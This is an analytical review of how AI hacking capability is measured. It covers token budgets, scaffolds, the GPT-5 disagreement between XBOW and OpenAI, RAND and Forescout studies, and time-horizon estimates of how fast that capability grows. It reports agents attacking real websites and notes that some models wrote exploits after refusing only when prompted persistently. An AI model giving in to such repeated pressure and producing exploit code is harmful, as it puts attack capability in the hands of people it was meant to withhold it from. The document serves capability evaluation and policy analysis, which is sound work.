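In this study, AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain from the models', and its samples were too small for precise success rates. But the findings are consistent with a larger AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which examined ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to find their limits.

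The effect is much weaker in some other fields. On one set of software engineering tasks, McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, and the average score rose by only 0.3 points. A hacking test may therefore need a larger budget than a coding test.

A larger budget also costs more, so Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes.

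At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10. If 30% of such attempts succeeded, as in the illustration, each success would cost about $33. On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as they increased the budget per attempt. Attempts with very small budgets almost never succeed, so that money is wasted, while most of the extra money in a very large budget goes to attempts that have already gone wrong.

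A larger budget can raise the success rate but use more tokens per success. If every attempt in AISI's illustration used its whole budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the small budget (2 million divided by 5%) and 167 million with the large one. An attacker who could retry freely might prefer many short attempts, unless those attempts only ever succeeded on the same few easy tasks.

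### Several models and several teams

A team can also run models side by side, rather than mixing them in one conversation as XBOW's alloys do. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes an agent that won a hacking contest this way. A small, fast model quickly solved the easiest puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked slowly on those that needed deeper reasoning. Another model coordinated the work, passing useful discoveries from the other agents to any agent that seemed stuck. The contest result can't be credited to any one model.

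A score also depends on the skill of the people building the scaffold, and that skill doesn't carry over reliably from one set of tasks to another. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports the results of two open contests Palisade held in March 2025. In the first, four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. One of the four had taken about 500 hours to develop and another 17 hours, while a third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent, with instructions for hacking puzzles. The scaffold Palisade had used to score 95% on InterCode solved 14.

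The second contest had 62 puzzles. The agent that had taken 500 hours solved 20 of them, Palisade's version of Claude Code solved five, and Palisade's InterCode scaffold solved two. About two thirds of the puzzles required the agent to connect to another machine, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. Someone who saw only the InterCode result would have badly underestimated what AI agents could do in that contest.

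Contests like these could have given vendors comparable scores, since everyone attacks the same targets at the same time. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell AI hacking tools, but none took part. A tenth start-up joined without a targeted invitation. Palisade guessed that the nine did not need to prove their products in public, or relied on other evidence such as bug bounty rankings.

### The disagreement over GPT-5

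In August 2025, OpenAI and XBOW published very different assessments of how well GPT-5 could hack. OpenAI found it comparable to an older model, o3. According to de Moor and Ziegler's post for XBOW, in OpenAI's tests GPT-5 scored slightly below o3 on capture-the-flag tasks and solved none of the simulated networks without help.

XBOW then put GPT-5 into its own scaffold, and the success rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The company also reran the previous week's live demonstration, in which its agent attacked real websites listed on HackerOne. With GPT-5 as the only change, the agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The order of the runs probably did not favour GPT-5, because any weaknesses the websites' owners had fixed in between would have made the second run harder.

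Other measurements also improved with GPT-5. The median successful attack took 17 steps, down from 24. In tests for one kind of weakness that lets an attacker read private files, the share of false alarms fell from 18% to zero. In a single run, GPT-5 found 70% of the weaknesses that the previous set-up had found, while the previous set-up found only 23% of those GPT-5 found. If both percentages describe the same pair of runs, GPT-5 found about three times as many weaknesses.

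De Moor and Ziegler argued that XBOW's platform had unlocked an ability that OpenAI's tests missed. The platform has tools designed for language models, separate agents for different kinds of weakness and a coordinator to direct them. But both scores came from this platform, 55% for an alloy of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini and 79% for GPT-5, so the 24-point rise measures the change of model and not what the platform contributed. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a different model, o3, in its own scaffold, so both results can be correct.

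Two further scores would settle more of the disagreement. GPT-5's score on XBOW's tasks in a plain scaffold would show how much XBOW's platform added, and o3's score on the platform would show whether OpenAI's comparison missed a real difference between the models. De Moor and Ziegler gave no score for o3 but said they "didn't get much joy" out of it, which suggests that GPT-5 was much better than o3 in XBOW's scaffold, even though the two were about equal in OpenAI's.

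A shortage of attempts is unlikely to explain OpenAI's result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from the same month, describes running each puzzle 16 times and reporting the chance that at least one of 12 runs would succeed. If OpenAI scored GPT-5 the same way, its score already allowed for 12 attempts per puzzle. OpenAI's tests could also show large gains. TechInformed reported that the company's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months.

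The way GPT-5 worked may be a better explanation. De Moor and Ziegler saw it write long, correct sequences of commands that explored a website and then acted on whatever they found. Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, a test for OpenAI, found GPT-5's work sophisticated but unreliable, because it sometimes identified the right path and then failed to follow it. A platform that sends many agents at the same target can tolerate such lapses, because another agent may follow the path the first one abandoned.

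OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5 documentation, as quoted by de Moor and Ziegler, that "these evaluation results likely represent lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. That caveat is reasonable for each model's score, but it undermines the comparison between GPT-5 and o3. If both scores are lower bounds, equal scores don't show that the models are equally capable.

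The GPT-5 case is therefore good evidence against relying on a single plain scaffold to rank models, but weaker evidence that plain scaffolds usually understate ability by a lot. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's standard scaffolds, one of which is a very simple loop of acting and observing, with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither coding agent did better than METR's scaffolds, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

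But METR tested general-purpose coding agents, while XBOW built its scaffold specifically for breaking into websites. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds made for a particular benchmark can outperform a general one. A scaffold's fit with the task may matter more than how elaborate it is, which would also explain why Palisade's agent did well on InterCode and badly in the second contest.

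### The RAND puzzles

Two studies by the research organization RAND show how quickly a result can become outdated when the model and the scaffold improve together. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them using AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three chains of hacking puzzles. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills, but the gains were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

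In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every puzzle, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process froze.

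The practical conclusion for policymakers is that puzzles that had defeated people with chatbots in 2025 were within reach of anyone who could install Claude Code in 2026. But the comparison can't show how much of this came from better models, because people in the trial asked a chatbot for advice and carried out the attack themselves, while in the retest newer models ran the commands and saw the results directly. Refusals may also have mattered, since half of the participants with AI access had a model decline to answer them.

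Running the 2025 models in Claude Code, or giving a new group of people the 2026 models as chatbots, would have separated these effects. In the retest, one model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the second model's time and cost on that target were too low. Sperisen and colleagues treat this reuse as a finding about real attacks, because an incompletely repaired system may be easier to break into again.

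### Comparable scores or best scores

Testers who keep the scaffold and budget fixed can compare models released years apart, but they understate what the models can do, especially those that make better use of tools and tokens. Using the best scaffold available at the time brings the measurement closer to what a capable attacker could do, but scores can then rise because of better scaffolds as well as better models.

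An obvious remedy is to publish both kinds of score, using the lower one for the trend and the higher one as a better guide to what the model can do. This works well for token budgets. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, at a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on a 32-step network attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AISI also reported that raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, which would take a model averaging 9.8 steps to about 15.6.

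McFadyen and colleagues go further and recommend reporting the whole curve of success against tokens, then comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range. This takes little more work than testing at the largest budget alone, because the tester can record how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded and calculate the score at every smaller budget from the same runs. The method assumes that a model would have behaved the same way under a tighter limit, which might not hold if the scaffold shows the model how many tokens it has left.

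The effect of changing the scaffold is harder to predict, because scaffolds don't form a scale from less to more. We can't be sure from a run in one scaffold how the model would have done in another, so each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test. A "best" score is therefore only the best that a particular team achieved. Some combinations may not work at all. Glazunov and Brand left the Mistral models out of their results because they could not get them to run reliably in the multi-step set-up.

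Two published series could show opposite trends. With the plain scaffold, GPT-4 scored 47% on InterCode and GPT-4o scored 30%. The best-effort results rose from the 40% that the benchmark's creators reported for GPT-4 to the 92% that Palisade reported for GPT-4o. Those four numbers alone don't show whether GPT-4o was better at hacking, or by how much. GPT-4's score in Palisade's final scaffold would settle this, at least for that scaffold.

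Publishing both series is therefore enough when the budget changes, but when the scaffold changes, the tester also has to rerun at least one older model. One rerun shows how much the new scaffold helped that model. Two or three reruns, on models of different strength, would begin to show whether stronger models gain more. The tester has to do the reruns while the older models are still available, and has to keep the old scaffold and targets working.

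## Forescout's test repeated after a year: what changed besides the models

In April 2026, the security company Forescout repeated a hacking test it had run a year earlier, using the same four tasks. Two of them required models to write exploits (attacks that make use of a weakness). The share of models that failed fell from 66% to 50% on the easier exploit task and from 93% to 75% on the harder one. Forescout's headline compared the 93% failure rate on the harder task in 2025 with the half of models that could now complete the easier one without human help, which made the improvement look larger. Forescout had also changed which models it tested and how they worked, so even the smaller falls on each task can't be attributed entirely to better models.

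### The 2025 study

Between February and April 2025, Forescout set out to test more than 50 language models. There were 17 commercial models, 16 open models that anyone can download, and 23 "underground" models, mostly from criminal forums and the messaging app Telegram. In two tasks, a model had to find a weakness in a short piece of code. In two others, it had to produce a working exploit against a small program from a public hacking game. Each model had up to five attempts at a task. Only models that solved the easier exploit task were supposed to move on to the harder one.

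The researchers played an opportunistic attacker with some technical knowledge. For bug-finding, they sent one prompt and judged the answer. For exploits, they ran the commands the model suggested, reported the results and steered it away from approaches that could not succeed. They also corrected small mistakes without telling the model. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested searching too narrow a range of values, and its exploit worked once the researchers widened the range.

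Even with this help, only DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved the harder exploit task, and no model solved all four tasks. IT Security Guru's *Forescout Vedere Labs shows "vibe hacking" isn't quite the threat* (2025) reported the conclusion that AI-driven hacking was not yet an imminent danger.

### The 44 models behind the percentages

Forescout could not properly test 12 of the underground models. Seven seemed abandoned, and the other five required subscriptions that the researchers did not buy. For the remaining 44 models, the failures in Forescout's result tables exactly match three of its four percentages: 21 models failed the easier bug-finding task (48%), 29 failed the easier exploit task (66%) and 41 failed the harder exploit task (93%).

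On the harder bug-finding task, 22 models failed outright and 11 gave partly correct answers, usually by noticing a related weakness. Forescout's published failure rate of 55% fits these results only if it counted two of those 11 as failures. Counting all 11 would raise the rate to 75%. In 2026, every model gave a fully correct answer, so the published figure understates the improvement in bug-finding if partly correct answers count as failures.

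The 93% failure rate has the opposite problem, because it includes 28 models that never tried the harder exploit task, mostly because they had failed the easier one. Of the 16 that did try it, 13 failed, or 81%. Counting the others as failures is reasonable, since they would probably have failed, but it means Forescout could have raised the failure rate just by adding weak models.

Some of the 44 were also near-duplicates. Five of the open entries were copies of two models at different levels of compression, and several underground services were front ends for commercial models such as GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears in the study's text but not in its table of 17 commercial models. Adding it would change each failure rate by less than two percentage points.

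### Eight models working alone

For the repeat, Forescout tested three commercial and five open models. It chose updated versions of the previous year's best performers and some new models that had done well on other organizations' benchmarks. It left out underground models because it found no convincing candidates. Each model ran as an agent in the code editor Visual Studio Code, with access to a command line and analysis tools. The researchers no longer guided the exploit work after the opening prompt.

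All eight models solved both bug-finding tasks. Four solved the easier exploit task, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder one.

| Models that succeeded | Easier exploit, 2025 | Easier exploit, 2026 | Harder exploit, 2025 | Harder exploit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 9 of 17 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 17 | 1 of 3 |
| Open | 0 of 16 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 5 |
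| Underground | 6 of 11 | not tested | 0 of 11 | not tested |
| All | 15 of 44 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 44 | 2 of 8 |

The failure rate fell by 16 and 18 points on the two tasks, not by the 43 points the headline suggests. The 2026 group also had only eight models, so these falls could be due to chance. If eight of the 52 results from both years were picked at random, they would be at least as good as the 2026 group's about one time in three on the easier task and one time in six on the harder one.

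Press coverage made the contrast look even stronger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* repeated the 93% and "half" figures and implied that the new study had covered 50 models. ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns* reported that more than half of the models could generate exploits autonomously, but the actual figure was exactly half.

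### The choice of models

Removing the weaker groups from the 2025 results erases the fall in the failure rate on the easier exploit task. The commercial models alone had a rate of 47% that year, slightly lower than the 50% for all models in 2026.

Forescout's side-by-side table pairs each of five 2026 models with a 2025 model from the same developer. Three of the older models solved the easier exploit task and two solved the harder one, all with human help. Without human help, two of the newer models solved the easier task and one solved the harder one. The success rate on exploits therefore fell within these pairs, and the overall improvement depended on dropping most of the 2025 models and adding three new ones, including Kimi K2.5.

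DeepSeek's exploit results look flat or sharply worse depending on which older model is the baseline. Forescout compared DeepSeek v3.2 with a small DeepSeek model that it had run on its own equipment in 2025 and that had failed every task. It could instead have used DeepSeek V3, which it had reached through DeepSeek's online service and counted as commercial. V3 had solved both exploit tasks with help, whereas v3.2, working without help, failed the easier one.

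The open models clearly got better at finding bugs. None of the 16 tested in 2025 gave a fully correct answer to either bug-finding task, while all five tested in 2026 solved both. Part of this gain probably came from size, because in 2025 Forescout used compressed models that fit on its own machines. The Qwen model in its comparison grew from 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 397 billion.

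### Autonomy and refusals

The three leading commercial product lines show how the change in working conditions complicates the comparison:

| Product line | 2025 model, with human help | 2026 model, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7: easier exploit only | Opus 4.6: both |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: both | Gemini 3 Pro: easier exploit only |
| OpenAI | o3-mini-high: both | GPT-5.3-Codex: neither, refused |

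Forescout suggested that Gemini 3 Pro did worse because nobody was there to correct it. The researchers saw agents abandon their original plan to fix minor errors in commands. In 2025, a person would have fixed those errors and kept the model to its plan.

Agents also benefit from running commands themselves, as in the RAND retest. According to ITPro, Forescout's head of research, Daniel dos Santos, called the rise of agents the main change of the past year. Forescout's data can't confirm this, because the company did not run any model under both sets of conditions. For exploits, the 2026 conditions were probably harder overall, because the 2025 researchers had already run commands and reported the output, and had also supplied judgement.

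Refusals are a separate problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company launched under its precautions for "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it to refuse clearly malicious requests, added automated monitoring, and warned that these measures might affect legitimate security work. The model's zero on the exploit tasks may therefore be partly due to safeguards that OpenAI added because the model might be more capable.

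Forescout asked whether an inexperienced attacker could use these models, and for that question a refusal counts as a failure. As a measure of ability, a refusal is closer to a missing result. Without GPT-5.3-Codex, the failure rates are 43% on the easier exploit task and 71% on the harder one. If it had solved both tasks instead of refusing, the rates would have been 38% and 63%.

Forescout attributed the refusals to stricter policies at OpenAI. Complaints it found on criminal forums about the guardrails on newer ChatGPT models support this. But the 2026 test also had no person to keep prompting the models, which may have contributed. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 refused in its first three attempts and cooperated in the fourth, while o3-mini-high wrote its exploit for the easier task only after persistent prompting.

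### What the repeat establishes

The best models' results measure progress better than the failure rates do, because adding or removing weak models doesn't change what the best one achieved. In 2025, no model solved all four tasks, even with a person steering the exploit work. A year later, two models solved all four without help, and one of them was an open model. Forescout tested far fewer models the second time, so it had fewer chances of finding a good one.

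That is good evidence that attackers had better tools in 2026, though it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the agent software. The tasks came from public sources, so newer models may also have seen solutions in training. Bug-finding is the cleanest comparison because no human helped in either year. All three commercial model lines went from a partly correct answer on the harder bug-finding task to a correct one, but the 2026 models had tools that the 2025 models lacked.

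Another part of the 2026 study shows that the four tasks are a poor guide to performance on real software. Forescout gave the eight models an old version of OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages on Wi-Fi networks, and asked them to find weaknesses that would let an attacker take control. Forescout already knew of some and had removed several of the easier ones. Each model had five runs. Only 5 of the 40 runs found a real weakness, and these came from three models. Forescout classed 28 runs as false alarms.

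Kimi K2.5 had solved all four original tasks but raised a false alarm in every run on OpenNDS. DeepSeek v3.2 had failed the easier exploit task, yet it found a real weakness once. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three runs, and in one it found a weakness that Forescout's analysts had missed. Forescout would not have seen the false alarms in the original bug-finding tasks, because it did not measure false alarms in 2025 and each of those tasks contained a real weakness.

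### What would have made it a usable trend

Forescout's repeated test came closer to measuring a trend than most of the score comparisons in earlier sections. Forescout, a vendor, returned to the same tasks to measure a year's progress and published each model's result both times. This is further evidence against the claim that vendors published only snapshots.

Running a few 2025 models in the 2026 set-up would have been the most useful addition. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a good choice because it had solved both exploit tasks with help. If it had failed the harder task without help, that would suggest that Gemini 3 Pro scored lower because it had to work alone. If it had succeeded, Gemini 3 Pro's failure would need another explanation.

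Cost was not much of an obstacle. Forescout used about 12 million tokens on all of DeepSeek v3.2's tasks, which cost less than $0.70. The same number of tokens would cost about $300 even at $25 per million, the highest rate Forescout quoted for Claude Opus 4.6.

More exploit tasks would also have helped, because with only two, each one counts for 50 percentage points of a model's score. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, the standard error of its score is about 35 points with two tasks and 11 with twenty. The bug-finding tasks are saturated, so a third round would need to add harder ones to measure further improvement.

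A third round would also need a rule for choosing models, such as the newest leading model from each of a fixed list of developers, and a rule for handling refusals. Forescout has since joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security teams access to Claude with fewer restrictions. By default, Claude's Opus and Sonnet models block exploitation research, and Anthropic lists exploit development under the program's "Red Team" tier. A third round could use ordinary access to test what an attacker can easily obtain, or approved access to test what the model can do, but switching between the two from one year to the next would make the results hard to compare.

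Comparing scores across a product line may become misleading. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic experimented with reducing that model's hacking ability during training. A lower score for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6 could therefore reflect a deliberate choice by the developer, even with every safeguard switched off.

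Forescout's later tests used different targets. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes researchers using Claude to adapt an exploit from one industrial controller to another. The attempt ended by disabling the device. In November 2026, Forescout reported 99 confirmed weaknesses, 66 of them new, in ten pieces of networking software. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the work took about 90 hours, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier project. Seven of the ten had been in that project, so this was partly another repeat. But the 90 hours did not include building the system, which relied on 32 scanning rules that the researchers had developed with the help of records from earlier investigations.

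## Measuring growth by the human time that tasks take

The best-known estimates of how fast AI hacking ability is growing are based on how long tasks take people. In the most recent estimates, the length of task that the best models can solve has doubled every 4.7 to 5.7 months since 2024. The studies' results agree much more closely on this rate than on how long the tasks are.

### Three ways to join separate results

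Two test results are comparable only if something connects them, most directly a shared set of tasks. Anthropic, for example, gave six models the same 18 weaknesses in the Firefox browser, along with the software changes that fixed them, and asked for a working demonstration of each weakness. Every model had three trials per weakness and 3 million tokens per trial. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 2 of the 18, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports steady improvement over 18 months on easy and medium private puzzles, using a fixed set of puzzles at each level. Irregular averaged the scores of the best models available at each date, so its curves don't show how much any one model improved on another.

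Evaluators can also use shared tasks to measure the gap between two models in months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and about as well on cyber ranges as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. It could make this estimate only because it had results for older models on the same tasks.

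If two benchmarks use different tasks, a model tested on both can link them, as GPT-5 links XBOW's 2025 and 2026 benchmarks. At least two such models, of different ability, are needed to show whether the harder benchmark lowered weaker models' scores more.

A common difficulty scale extends this idea to many tests at once. Exam designers use such scales to compare students who sat different papers. They give each student an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, and assume that

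chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *β*))),

where *a* controls how sharply success rises with ability. If enough students answered overlapping sets of questions, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, does something similar for AI models by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. The index includes XBOW's web benchmark, with results for six models, and a set of network scenarios from Irregular. A vendor's snapshot can therefore contribute to a trend if it covers enough models that others have also tested. Irregular confirmed that its scores from different AI developers were comparable, but Epoch AI could not confirm further details with XBOW.

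The index accounts for some differences between tests. A few of its benchmarks count a task as solved if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts succeeds, which makes them easier, but the fitted difficulty can reflect this as long as the same rule applies to every model. When OpenAI rebuilt its test of hacking puzzles, Epoch AI entered the old and new versions as separate benchmarks.

The index has no natural unit. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty while halving *a*. Epoch AI could say that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line through earlier models, but nobody can tell from the model's position on the index alone how big a job it could handle. To make index values concrete, Epoch AI has to convert them back into benchmark scores.

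### From test results to a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of tasks in human working time, a method it introduced in a 2025 study of software tasks, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the resulting measure, an AI agent's time horizon, as the task length, in human expert time, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability.

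The first step is to find out how long each task takes a human expert, ideally by timing several people. The tester then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a logistic curve, using the formula above with the logarithm of the human time *t* as the difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − log₂ *t*))).

The chance of success is 50% when log₂ *t* equals *θ*, so the 50% horizon is

*h*₅₀ = 2^*θ*.

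For 80%, the odds of success must be four to one. That requires *a*(*θ* − log₂ *t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives

*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ / 2^(1.39/*a*).

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 20 at each of five lengths. These numbers are invented:

| Human time | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min | 1,024 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 20 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| ln(solved / failed) | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 | −2.20 |

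The bottom row falls by 1.10 each time task length quadruples, which is two doublings, so *a* is 0.55. The model solved half of the 64-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 64 / 2^2.52, or about 11 minutes. Real results don't fall exactly on a curve as these do, so a computer finds the curve that fits them best.

The last step repeats this for models released at different dates and fits an exponential. If the horizon is *H*₀ at the start and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months

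log₂ *H* = log₂ *H*₀ + *m*/*d*.

This is a straight line with slope 1/*d*. Suppose four models, released six months apart, have horizons of 8, 16, 64 and 64 minutes. Their base-2 logarithms are 3, 4, 6 and 6. The best-fitting line rises by 0.183 per month, so the doubling time is 1/0.183, or 5.5 months. With so few models, a single release can change the estimate a lot. It would be 4 months without the last model and 6 months without the first.

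If every human time were too short by the same factor, all the horizons would be too short, but the doubling time would still be correct. An error that is larger for long tasks than for short ones makes the doubling time wrong too.

A time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace with a given chance of success, as Kwa explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*. Despite the name, it isn't how long an AI can work by itself, because models usually finish much faster than people. Kwa, who worked on METR's study, also put the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction. Horizons differ much more than that between kinds of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, so nobody could assume that its software horizons applied to hacking.

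### Six minutes in 2025

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to hacking. Sean Peters was a software engineer who ran the study as a hobby project and paid for it personally. It used five sets of tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | Source of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates, some anchored by doing the task |
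| NL2Bash | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| InterCode-CTF | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYUCTF | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| CyBench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First solution in a real contest |

The first two sets contain short command-line exercises, some as small as filling in one missing word. The method needs tasks this much simpler than a real attack because the oldest models could do little else, and it cannot fit a curve for a model that fails every task.

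Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and that horizons had doubled roughly every five months since 2019. METR had reported a horizon of about an hour for software, doubling around every seven months. Peters thought this format would help policymakers, who can easily understand that a model solves six-minute tasks half the time.

The human times were the study's main weakness. Only the 40 CyBench tasks had times from real contests, and those came from the fastest team in the world that day. Peters used them as reference points to estimate times for the other tasks, relying more on AI as the tasks got harder. When a reader objected that an ordinary expert would take longer, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap between the study's result and METR's one-hour figure.

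The doubling time may be less affected. If an ordinary expert always takes five times as long as the fastest team, the horizon becomes 30 minutes and the doubling time stays at five months. But the gap could easily be wider on hard tasks. If each doubling of the winning team's time adds 1.2 doublings to an ordinary expert's time, then horizons measured in an ordinary expert's time double every 5/1.2, or about 4.2, months.

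The oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, were built only to continue a piece of text, so Peters prompted them with worked examples on the command-line exercises and recorded a zero for every puzzle without running it. The zeros are surely right. However, a line that reaches six minutes in June 2025 and doubles every five months passes through about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, the date Peters used for GPT-2. If GPT-2's horizon was anywhere near that line, it was far below the shortest task, which took half a second, and the logistic curve is little more than a guess outside the range of the tasks.

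Peters also gave each model only one attempt per task. The small o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Peters attributed to chance. Few tasks took longer than ten minutes, so a handful of lucky successes could shift a strong model's horizon.

Some models searched the web for published solutions until Peters restricted their network access. Models could still use solutions they had seen in training. This could make the trend too steep, because newer models have had more opportunity to see them.

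Peters's forecast shows how much small differences in the rate matter. Peters wrote that the horizon might reach a full week in a little over five years. At exactly five months per doubling, going from six minutes to 168 hours takes 10.7 doublings, or about four and a half years. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take about three and a half years.

### Three hours in 2026

Peters went on to found Lyptus Research, a small AI safety group in Sydney, which published a larger version of the study in April 2026. All the longer tasks in the first study had been contest puzzles, so Peters and Jack Payne had planned to add two benchmarks built from real software weaknesses, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. They had also wanted several runs per task, more models and time estimates from a professional.

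The new study drew on 291 tasks, and ten professional hackers helped calibrate how long the tasks take humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lyptus found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months when counting only models released since 2024. The 50% horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex (3.1 hours) and Opus 4.6 (3.2 hours) were both above the fitted lines. The open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months, or one recent doubling time, behind the best closed models, so it could handle tasks about half as long as they could at the time.

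The difference between 9.8 and 5.7 months may reflect a sharp acceleration, but only three of the 15 models came out before 2024, with none between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in 2024. The slope of the early part therefore depends heavily on GPT-2. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds, about a thousand times longer than the 0.03 seconds implied by Peters's earlier line. That gap is large enough to explain why one study found a doubling time of five months since 2019 and the other nearly ten.

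The two growth rates since 2024 are close, but the time horizons themselves are far apart. Working back from 3.2 hours in February 2026 at 5.7 months per doubling gives a horizon of a little over an hour for June 2025. The true figure on Lyptus's scale may be somewhat lower, because the newest models were above the trend line, but it is still many times Peters's six minutes. More accurate human times probably account for much of the difference, though the tasks and the models' budgets also changed.

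The token budget had a similarly large effect on the level. Lyptus normally allowed 2 million tokens. When it raised the limit to 10 million on tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. In doublings, that is

log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 1.76,

and 1.76 × 5.7 is about ten. One change of budget moved the same model as far as ten months of progress along the trend. Part of the gain may have come from simply having a second try at the failed tasks.

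According to The Decoder, Lyptus took this as a sign that it was still underestimating the rate of progress. Rerunning one model isn't enough to show that, because the estimated rate would be too low only if newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did. That is plausible, given what AISI and Irregular found on their own tasks.

Lyptus Research did this work on two grants totalling $73,000 and went over budget, according to its request for further funding, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*. METR's Joel Becker, who had recommended the grants, called the human time estimates reasonable and said the study compared favourably with AISI's. Becker was hardly a neutral judge, but he knew the method well and also criticized the study. His best guess was that the newest models would saturate all the tasks.

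### AISI's capped series

AISI has built a similar series using its own private tasks and relied more on timing people directly. Each task tests a skill such as web exploitation or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It mostly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

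All models get a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps the results comparable and lets AISI calculate a horizon for recent models, which solve too many of the tasks without it.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability. In the formulas above, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on *a*, so equal doubling times suggest that *a* stayed roughly constant. In other words, newer models could do longer tasks without being noticeably more or less erratic.

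By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the 80% horizon's doubling time to 4.7 months. That estimate covers the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one, so three months of new evidence would have roughly doubled a one-year forecast.

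AISI described the change as an acceleration. Some of it could also come from the choice of period, if the earlier estimate went further back than late 2024. Lyptus's two rates come from the same study and differ only because they cover different periods.

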